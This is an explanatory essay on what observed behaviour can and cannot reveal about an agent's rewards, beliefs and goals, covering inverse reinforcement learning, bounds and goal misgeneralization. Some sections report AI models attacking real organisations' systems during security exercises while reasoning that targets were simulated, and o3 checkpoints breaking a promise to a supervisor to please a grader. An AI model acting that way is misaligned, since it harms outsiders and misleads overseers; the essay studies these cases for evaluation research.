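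A small error in the assumed model of choice can do serious damage. Suppose a technician has a safe button and a dangerous button, and pressing the dangerous one is 1,000 units worse. The technician's hand slips 1% of the time, regardless of the stakes. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 will infer that the dangerous button is worse by only log 99, or about 4.6 units. Given the true stakes, the Boltzmann model predicts that the technician would almost never press the dangerous button, which differs from the actual behaviour by only one percentage point. Yet the inferred loss is more than 200 times too small. An assistant relying on it would accept a 10% chance of the dangerous outcome in exchange for a benefit of 1 unit.

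If the observer allowed for slips, the same 1% would fit a loss of any size. The Boltzmann model gives a precise answer only because it assumes that mistakes that lead to larger losses are rarer.

Assuming the wrong discount factor γ can cause similar trouble. If an agent is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and a larger one in twenty steps, the larger reward must be about 28 if γ = 0.95 and about 82 if γ = 0.9.

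Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of how the agent chooses led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options the agent had can be catastrophic for the inference. More data doesn't help when the agent's mistakes are systematic and the observer assumes they are random. If someone forgets their umbrella on nine wet mornings out of ten, such an observer will become increasingly confident that the person likes getting wet.

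### Beliefs and values

Even if an agent pursues its goal sensibly, its behaviour can fit opposite goals when its beliefs are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger. She stays in, and the better hand will now take the money. She may want to win and believe, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better.

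Beliefs and values can also trade off continuously. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets. Bet 1 pays off in state 1 and bet 2 pays off in state 2. If the agent thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.8, and values the payoffs at 1 and 3, the bets are worth

0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

An agent that considers the states equally likely and values the payoffs at 1.6 and 1.2 gets the same results:

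0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6

For any probability q strictly between 0 and 1, payoffs worth 0.8/q and 0.6/(1 − q) fit equally well. There are two observable products and three unknowns, so the solutions that fit form a curve, even if the observer sees choices between every possible mixture of the bets.

The ambiguity matters because the two agents can act differently when they get new information. Suppose they learn that a fair coin will now decide the state. To the first agent, bet 1 is then worth 0.5 and bet 2 is worth 1.5, so it switches to bet 2. To the second agent, the bets are still worth 0.8 and 0.6, so it stays with bet 1.

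Ordinary evidence may not tell the two agents apart. Suppose both instead see a clue that is twice as likely in state 2 as in state 1. By Bayes' rule, the first agent's probability for state 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Bet 1 is now worth 0.67 to the first agent and bet 2 is worth 1. For the second agent, the values are 0.53 and 0.8, so both agents switch to bet 2. The clue doubles the value of bet 2 relative to bet 1, whatever the agent believed before.

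### Bets in which the agent has no stake

Economists call an agent's utility *state-dependent* if the value of a payoff depends on which state occurs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband might recover within a year. She thinks the chance is 10%. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal her probability.

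This example comes from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage, who had a theory for inferring people's probabilities from their bets. Savage wrote that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Other theorists saw the problem as a matter of normalisation, since we can predict all the woman's bets by assuming that money has the same value to her in both states. Tsakas replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets. An investor might ask a property expert about future house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house.

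Tsakas solves this by asking about a related event, called a *proxy*, in which the woman has no stake once she knows whether her husband has recovered. Suppose he is in a drug trial where he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. If he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he took, and the same is true if he hasn't. The researcher can therefore use ordinary bets to find out how likely she thinks it is, in each case, that he took the placebo.

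Say that her answers are 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. If x is her overall probability of recovery in the trial, these have to average to the known 50%:

0.25x + 0.5625(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.2. The probability that he takes the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so his chance of recovery on the placebo is 0.05/0.5 = 10%. She believes his chance of recovery without the trial is also 10%.

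Tsakas proves that this works for any finite number of states and a broad range of proxies. Once the beliefs are known, ordinary choices also identify the utilities. If there is no drug trial, the proxy could be whether a doctor who predicted recovery is an expert or a charlatan. The proxy has to be informative, since a drug with no effect would make both of her answers 50% and leave x undetermined. The method also assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas describes an adjustment for people who don't. The researcher still can't test whether she has a stake in the proxy, but can choose a proxy in which she seems unlikely to have one.

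### Did the models think it was a simulation?

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

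Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to completing a task and −w to harming a real outsider, and thinks the outsider is real with probability q. It goes ahead if qw is less than 1. A model with q = 0.02 and w = 10 and a model with q = 0.5 and w = 0.4 both have an expected loss of 0.2 from the harm, so both go ahead. If they knew the outsider was real, the first would stop but the second wouldn't.

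When Anthropic published its initial report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

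For the new assessment, researchers reread the reasoning, paused the records to ask the models questions, and examined the models' internal activity. They also edited the records and let the models continue from there:

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
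| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was real | It never went ahead by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |
| Internal research model | A fictional company's name in place of a real one | It stopped 0% of the time instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It always stopped |
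| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was long established | It engaged with the target 67% of the time instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged 23% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | It never engaged |

The belief that mattered for Opus 4.7 was about authorisation, not about whether it was in a simulation. When researchers asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission. But when they asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, so it had barely examined its belief that it was authorised.

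Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that w is more than 1. It didn't stop when the evidence was merely strong, so w is probably less than the value of 1/q at that point. If the signs had raised q to 0.5, w would be between 1 and 2, but if q was still only 0.05, w could be as high as 20. The edited records narrow the range of explanations but don't show how much weight the model gave to harm. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because a model that learns a host is real may also infer that attacking it won't help with the exercise, in which case it would stop even if it cared only about the task.

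Asking the model for q didn't settle it either. Mythos 5 once put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway. In another test, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when promised that its answer would stay private, and 13% of the time otherwise.

Anthropic also showed the evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly concluded this in its original reasoning for only about 1% of actions. This test is similar in spirit to Tsakas's method, since the copies had no task that their answers could jeopardise. But they also lacked the rest of the record, so their answers show that the model could recognise the evidence but don't establish what it believed during the incident.

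The evidence from inside the model was weaker. Researchers used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic considered these results inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. Biased reasoning makes it harder to separate q from w, because the model's belief then depends partly on what it is trying to do. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it carried out the plan,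 the share had fallen almost to zero.

A similar question arose when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI initially couldn't say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

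A low q alone does not easily explain this, unless the model's answers don't reflect the belief it acts on. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator can follow this advice without knowing q or w. A model whose reasoning lowers q whenever it has a task to finish can do as much damage as one with a low w, although a developer might need to train them differently.

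## Narrowing a continuous family, or reporting what survives it

An evaluator can sometimes act without knowing which member of a continuous family is correct, but many decisions depend on which one it is. In those cases, the evaluator can collect data that would differ between the members, add and defend an assumption that excludes most of them, or report only the conclusions that hold for every member.

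### A second environment

The two-state world shows how new data can help. Its agent goes from A to B 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time, with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. This behaviour does not determine v(A) and v(B), the values the agent places on the two states. Suppose the observer rewires A as before, so that "go" returns the agent to A and "stay" takes it to B, but leaves the reward for each action in each state unchanged. The agent then chooses "stay" 87.5% of the time in A and 87.4% in B.

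Let D be v(B) − v(A) in the original world, and D′ the same difference in the rewired world. In A, the log-odds of choosing "go" over "stay" depend on the two rewards and on where each action leads:

Original: log(0.8/0.2) = r(A, go) − r(A, stay) + 0.9D

Rewired: log(0.125/0.875) = r(A, go) − r(A, stay) − 0.9D′

Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown rewards and gives 0.9(D + D′) = 3.33. In B, the actions lead where they always did, so the same subtraction gives

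0.9(D − D′) = log(0.9/0.1) − log(0.874/0.126) = 0.26

The solution is D ≈ 2.0 and D′ ≈ 1.7. If we set v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 2 in the formula for the family, we get the rewards in the first column:

| | Reward with v(A) = 0 | Same reward, with the lowest set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **A, stay** | −1.61 | 0.41 |
| **A, go** | −2.02 | 0 |
| **B, stay** | 0.09 | 2.12 |
| **B, go** | −0.30 | 1.72 |

So the agent gets about 1.7 more per step for being in B than in A, and about 0.4 more for "stay" than for "go". This narrows the two-dimensional family to a constant shift, because we can now only add the same amount to v(A) and v(B), which raises every reward equally. The shift doesn't affect what the agent does in either world, so we can fix it by convention. It would matter if someone added an exit that ended the episode, because an agent with higher rewards has more to lose by leaving.

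Neither of the rewards we compared when we first derived the family survives. The one with D = 0 predicts the agent will still choose "go" 80% of the time in A. The one with D = 10 predicts it will almost never choose "go" in A and leave B 91% of the time.

We can also use the second policy to check the model. Two policies supply four independent numbers, but the reward has only three, ignoring the constant. If the agent had chosen at random in both states of the rewired world, the equations would again have given D ≈ 2. But an agent with that reward chooses "stay" about 87% of the time, so no reward would fit both policies. The observer would have to conclude that something else had changed, such as the agent's goal or its reliability, or that the model was wrong from the start.

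Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they are *value-distinguishing*, meaning that the same change to the reward can be potential shaping in both environments only if at least one of the two potentials is constant. With ten states and four actions, this condition involves forty equations in twenty unknowns, so it usually holds if the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. A small change to the environment may not be enough. If every state keeps at least one action that works as before, each redirected action adds only one constraint, so a ten-state world would need at least nine redirected actions to leave only the constant undetermined.

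Cao and colleagues point out that identification can be weak even when the condition holds. Suppose that instead of rewiring A, the observer makes "go" fail 1% of the time. In theory this also identifies D, but telling D = 2 from D = 0 would take roughly 400,000 observations of each state in each world, compared with a dozen or so after the full rewiring.

Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent under two discount factors can also identify its reward, and in the two-state world any two are enough. An observer can't easily make an agent less patient, but can raise the chance that the episode ends at each step, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor if the agent knows about the change. Changing the discount factor doesn't help if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

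All this assumes that the reward doesn't change between environments. If rewards can depend on the next state, the new transitions from A could have any reward, so the equations for A don't narrow the family, which remains two-dimensional. A new discount factor avoids this problem because it creates no new transitions.

### Choosing the environments

An observer who can build any environment needs only a few of them. Amin and Singh study an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. In their first set of experiments, they pair up the states and let the agent stay or move to the other state in its pair. Its choice shows which state it prefers, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. A similar series of rounds finds the worst state.

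The observer then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state. It can stay there for good, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The observer finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of α, and can do so for all the states at once. With 1,024 states, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to place all the others to within 1% of the range. The experiments don't determine the reward's zero point or unit, but neither affects how an optimal agent behaves in these environments.

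Real observers rarely have this much control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. In one maze, the agent takes the shortest path to a square x. Its goal may be only to reach x, or it may also include a smaller reward at another square, y, on the way. A new maze in which x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four shows that the agent will settle for y if x is too far. In Amin and Singh's simulations of mazes with a hundred squares and a highest reward of 10, even the best of their single-maze methods misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average.

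If the experimenter has a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh recommend picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards, then repeating. Villin and colleagues adapt this idea to noisy agents. Their method first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then chooses the environment in which the agent's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. Villin and colleagues assume that the observer knows how noisy the agent is. If the observer is wrong about this, the estimated reward has an added error that more demonstrations don't remove.

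The order of environments can also matter. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments in which every reward that fits the agent's optimal behaviour in environment 1 also fits its behaviour in environment 2, but not the reverse. An observer who starts with environment 1 therefore learns nothing from adding environment 2.

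Observers don't always need to narrow the family to a single reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

### Comparing routes and demonstrators

Some environments contain enough variation on their own. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent with an entropy bonus, a fixed starting point and a deadline in a deterministic world. With β = 1, the agent takes each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. If one route is twice as common as another, its total is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The observer can therefore recover the total for every route, up to a constant.

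The observer has to solve a system of linear equations to get from totals to the rewards for individual steps. The system has one row for each route and one column for each action in each state. This works only if the routes are varied enough. Suppose the agent is a knight on a chessboard. It alternates between white and black squares, so all routes of the same length from the same start visit the same number of white squares. A bonus for landing on white would raise the totals of these routes equally, so the observer couldn't detect it under any deadline.

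Randomness can hide a reward more completely. In another example from Kim and colleagues, the next state is random whatever the agent does. One state might give 10 more reward than the others, but the agent can't make reaching it more likely, so it chooses its actions at random with or without the extra reward.

Variation can also come from having several demonstrators with the same goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer knows how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible performance. The observer rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would fall further short than that. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. One of the paper's guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the group's behaviour covers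 enough of the environment. The method's weakness is that an observer who overrates a demonstrator's competence may rule out the true reward.

So far, the observer could see the agent's actions, but videos often show only the effects of actions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television that keeps changing channel, perhaps because of a fault or because someone off-screen has the remote. If how often the channel changes depends on who is watching, and viewers can affect the television only through their actions, then those actions must cause the difference.

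Suppose the channel changes in 30% of minutes with one viewer and 70% with another, and that there are two hidden actions. The actions might change the channel with probabilities of 30% and 70%, in which case each viewer takes only one of them. Or the probabilities might be 0% and 100%, with both viewers mixing the actions. Any values in between also fit, so the ambiguity is continuous. Schur chooses the least extreme effects that can explain the data. He proves that this recovers the true effects and each viewer's policy, up to a relabelling of the actions, if the viewers are diverse enough. With two actions, this means one viewer must always take the first and another must always take the second. With more actions, the viewers can mix them to some extent.

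The relabelling might differ between situations, so that "action 1" means pressing the button in one and leaving it alone in another. Schur shows that if the actions' effects vary smoothly between connected situations, and no two actions ever have the same effect, then a single relabelling applies everywhere. A few examples with known actions are then enough to identify it.

### Adding an assumption

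If no new data are available, the observer can narrow the family by assuming something about the reward, for example that the two-state agent's reward depends only on which state it is in. The rewards for "stay" and "go" are then equal in each state, so they cancel. In A, this gives D = log(4)/0.9 = 1.54, but in B it gives D = log(9)/0.9 = 2.44. No single D satisfies both equations, so the assumption is inconsistent with the original policy. If the agent had stayed in B 80% of the time instead of 90%, both states would have given D = 1.54, and the observer could have identified the reward up to a constant from one environment.

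Other assumptions are never tested this way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors about sparsity and rank to choose among the rewards that fit the data. These priors favour simple rewards, but if several simple rewards fit, the data can't show that the agent has the selected one.

In a series of decisions, behaviour leaves one payoff in each state undetermined, as John Rust (1994) and later Magnac and Thesmar found. Economists most often fill this gap by setting one option's payoff to zero in every state. In a one-off choice, this is harmless because only the differences between payoffs affect behaviour. In a series of decisions, it does more than fix a zero point, because it assumes that the option's payoff is the same in every state.

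If we set the reward for "stay" to zero in both states of the two-state world, v(A) has to be 16.1 and v(B) 1.05 to fit the original behaviour. The inferred reward is then 14.9 for going from A to B and −15.7 for going back. This reward fits the original policy perfectly, but under it the agent would almost always choose "go" in A after the rewiring, whereas the real agent does so only 12.5% of the time.

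### Predictions that don't need the missing payoffs

Some predictions are the same for the whole family. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which ones. In one example, a firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost in every later period that it stays, and it gets a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low. The researcher knows how demand changes, the profit before fixed costs at each level of demand, and how often the firm enters and leaves, but not the entry cost, fixed cost or scrap value. To estimate these, researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

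| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Cost of entry | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| **Chance of entering when demand is low** | | | |
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The three sets of payoffs differ by potential shaping. With the model's discount factor of 0.95, assigning a potential of 10 to having been active lowers the scrap value by 10, raises the payoff from entering by 9.5 and lowers the payoff from staying by 0.5. This turns the first column into the second. A potential of −110 turns the first column into the third.

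A subsidy of 0.9 adds the same amount to the payoff from entering in every column. The columns still differ by the same shaping, so the predicted response is the same in all of them, and the researcher can predict the subsidy's effect without knowing what entry costs. The size of a 10% subsidy, however, depends on the entry cost, which the data don't determine. It is worth 0.9 under the true payoffs and 11.35 if the fixed cost is set to zero. If the scrap value is set to zero, the firm appears to be paid for entering, and the subsidy becomes a small tax.

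Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a prediction of behaviour to be identified. For many kinds of change, the researcher can check this condition using only the probabilities of moving between states. If a change affects only the payoffs, predictions are identified in every environment for just three kinds of change and combinations of them: adding amounts fixed in advance, multiplying all payoffs by the same number, and adding the same amount to every payoff. Predictions are also identified when an option is removed, if the remaining options work as before. So an engineer who adds a known bonus to an agent's reward can predict the response without knowing the original reward, but one who halves the reward for a single action usually can't.

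Correct assumptions about the payoffs can identify more predictions. Changing where actions lead usually makes predictions depend on the missing payoffs, as it did in the two-state world. But the prediction for a change in demand volatility is the same in all three columns of the table, because the researcher already knows how demand affects profits.

They also studied real decisions by American farmers about whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of leaving land unplanted were zero. They used the resale price of land to supply the missing numbers, and rejected that assumption. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns, but different responses to higher fertiliser costs, in some cases in opposite directions. For this test, they had to assume that resale prices reflect what the land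 is worth to farmers.

### Bounds

A prediction that isn't identified may still be limited to a range. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting such ranges instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey question and 60% of them say yes. We know nothing about the other 20%, so the share of the whole population who would say yes is between 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% and 48% + 20% = 68%. Asking more people won't narrow this range if 20% of them still refuse to answer.

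In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to score best on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the observer can see each outcome's score. They also assume that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer doesn't know what else the agent believes about cause and effect, so this time the goal is known and the ambiguity lies in the beliefs.

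One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient healthy blood pressure. If q is the share of patients who had healthy blood pressure in training, and s is the share who had it and recovered on a given treatment, the AI's estimate of that treatment's success rate in the new clinic must satisfy

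s ≤ estimate ≤ s + (1 − q)

The lower limit assumes that the treatment would fail for everyone whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and the upper limit assumes that it would work for all of them. The estimate is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The difference in favour of treatment 1 could range from −0.4 (0.4 − 0.8) to 0.8 (1 − 0.2), so the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 did better among the training patients who resemble those in the clinic.

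If 90% of the training patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the difference would have been between 0.35 and 0.55, and the AI would certainly have chosen treatment 1. In general, when the treatment has no effect on blood pressure, these bounds can determine the choice only if more than half of the training patients met the new condition. An evaluator who wants to predict what an AI will do in rare circumstances will therefore usually need further assumptions or tests in those circumstances.

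Watching the agent in more environments can narrow the range. But if the observer and the agent know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the range is always from −1 to 1. The range also depends on the other assumptions. If the AI has learned to pursue a proxy for health that is good in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the lower limit on the difference falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the upper limit rises from 0.8 to 0.82. If nothing ties the proxy to health, the behaviour places no limits on the difference.

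### Choosing for the worst case

People sometimes have to act before the family is small enough to give one answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods choose an arbitrary reward that fits the data and then act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action x that minimises

the largest loss L(r, x) over all rewards r that fit the data

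Suppose a robot has broken down on its way to either the depot or the charger, which are now 10 metres apart, and a helper has to tow it. The loss is the robot's final distance from its destination. A helper who tows it to one of the two could leave it 10 metres from the right one. Leaving it halfway between them limits the loss to 5 metres, although this isn't the best choice for either goal. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) had already used this kind of hedging to train agents from human demonstrations.

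The same approach can produce a single reward to report, but that reward may not fit the data. If the only candidates are a robot that cares entirely about the depot and one that cares entirely about the charger, the safest reward to report, measured by distance from the candidates, weights the depot and the charger equally. This reward is useful only as a hedge. It describes the robot incorrectly, for the same reason that averaging the two solutions for the two-goal agent was wrong.

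The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how well the data suit the task. For the medical AI, the safest single estimate of the difference between the treatments is 0.2, halfway between −0.4 and 0.8, and it could be wrong by up to 0.6. If the worst-case loss is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more data or, failing that, accepting a weaker guarantee.

Their results assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the approach fails for the original two-state family. Suppose an assistant had seen only the first policy and had to act for the agent in the rewired world. D could have any value, positive or negative, so whatever the assistant did, some reward in the family would make its loss larger than any given bound. Limiting the size of rewards makes the worst-case loss finite, but the safest action can then depend on the limit, which the observer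 has to justify on other grounds.

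## Designing and reading behavioural evaluations

A behavioural evaluation is a set of tests from which an evaluator tries to predict what an AI will do elsewhere.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021, formally published in 2022). The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which also ended the episode. The agents learned to play well. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agents mostly ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

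The reward had been correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "reach the end" required the same actions in every training level, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other.

Counting coins is a poor way to tell the two goals apart, because an agent can hit a coin by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore includes a baseline for how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from any interest in coins. The trained agent also ran straight past coins it could have collected.

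Even if an agent ignores the coin, its goal could be either to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these by letting the agent walk through the wall. All 114 times it got there, it walked through and kept going right. If we treat these as independent trials, the true rate of stopping is probably below 2.6%. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So an evaluator who inferred the goal from the critic would have reached a different answer from one who watched the agent move.

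"The coin" can also stand for several goals, because a coin has a colour, a shape and a position. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the line was in the way.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level but later found them anywhere. But retraining on more varied levels produces a new agent, so we can't infer the old agent's goal from the new one's behaviour.

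### From two goals to a continuum

If the agent may want both the coin and the end of the level, the ambiguity between them is continuous rather than discrete, as with the robot's depot and charger. Suppose the agent values the coin at w and the end of the level at 1 − w. In training it reaches both at the same moment and gets a total of 1, so every w fits its behaviour. Even a w of 1.5 fits, which would mean the agent dislikes reaching the end but accepts it to get the coin.

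To narrow the range, an evaluator could build levels with the coin and the exit in opposite directions, and end the episode when the agent reaches either. Otherwise the agent could collect both, and its route would show only which it wanted first. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the coin is 3 steps away and the exit is 8 steps away. An agent that chooses the coin must have

w × 0.9³ > (1 − w) × 0.9⁸

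which gives w > 0.371. If we swap the distances and the agent chooses the exit, w must be less than 0.629.

| Steps to coin | Steps to exit | Agent chooses | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Coin | Above 0.371 |
| 8 | 3 | Exit | Below 0.629 |
| 8 | 3 | Coin | Above 0.629 |
| 24 | 4 | Coin | Above 0.892 |

An agent that makes the first two choices goes to whichever target is closer. If it still does so when the distances differ by only one step, w is between 0.474 and 0.526. Strong preferences are harder to measure. An evaluator can conclude that w is above 0.9 only if the agent passes up the exit for a coin at least 21 steps further away, and that w is above 0.99 only if the coin is at least 44 steps further away. In small levels, an agent that cares a little about the exit may therefore behave exactly like one that doesn't care about it at all.

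These ranges also depend on the discount factor. If it were 0.99, the first two choices would put w between 0.487 and 0.513. An evaluator who doesn't know the discount factor should report the choices and the distances, and give w only as a range for each discount factor considered.

Evaluators can calculate in advance how informative a test will be. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines *goal revelation* as the mutual information between an agent's goal and the path it takes, which is the average number of bits an observer learns about the goal by watching. The paper develops this measure to study how much power people keep when working with AI, but the calculation applies to any agent. If an agent is equally likely to want only the coin or only the exit, a training level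 reveals 0 bits. A level with the two in opposite directions reveals 1 bit, or about 0.53 bits if the agent goes the wrong way 10% of the time.

A test can reveal little about an AI's goals for two reasons. Different goals may produce the same behaviour on the level used, in which case the evaluator needs a level where they lead to different behaviour. The evaluator needs a better record instead if the behaviour already differs but the record doesn't capture the difference.

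Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the measure does not depend on whether the agent achieves its goal. If every coin-seeker went to the exit and every exit-seeker to the coin, the test would still reveal 1 bit. The evaluator has to assume the agent is somewhat competent to know which path goes with which goal.

### Pleasing the user or the grader

An ambiguity like the one between the coin and the exit also arises in language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to do what people want and a model that tries to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

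The simplest test is to change that belief and see whether the behaviour changes. When the researchers tried this on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it didn't matter much which authority's preferences they changed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might copy the grader's preferences because it thinks users share them.

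They therefore set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe what each authority prefers but not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate behaviour it has read about. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.

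If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the result is the log-odds gap

log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the authority each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that version, in part because the original model already favoured the grader.

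They then studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during training, while those between other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. For this test, the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

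| Model | Behaviour | Gap in favour of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | Breaking the promise | 16 points (40% against 24%) |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Breaking the promise | 78 points (87% against 9%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Coding style | 33 points |
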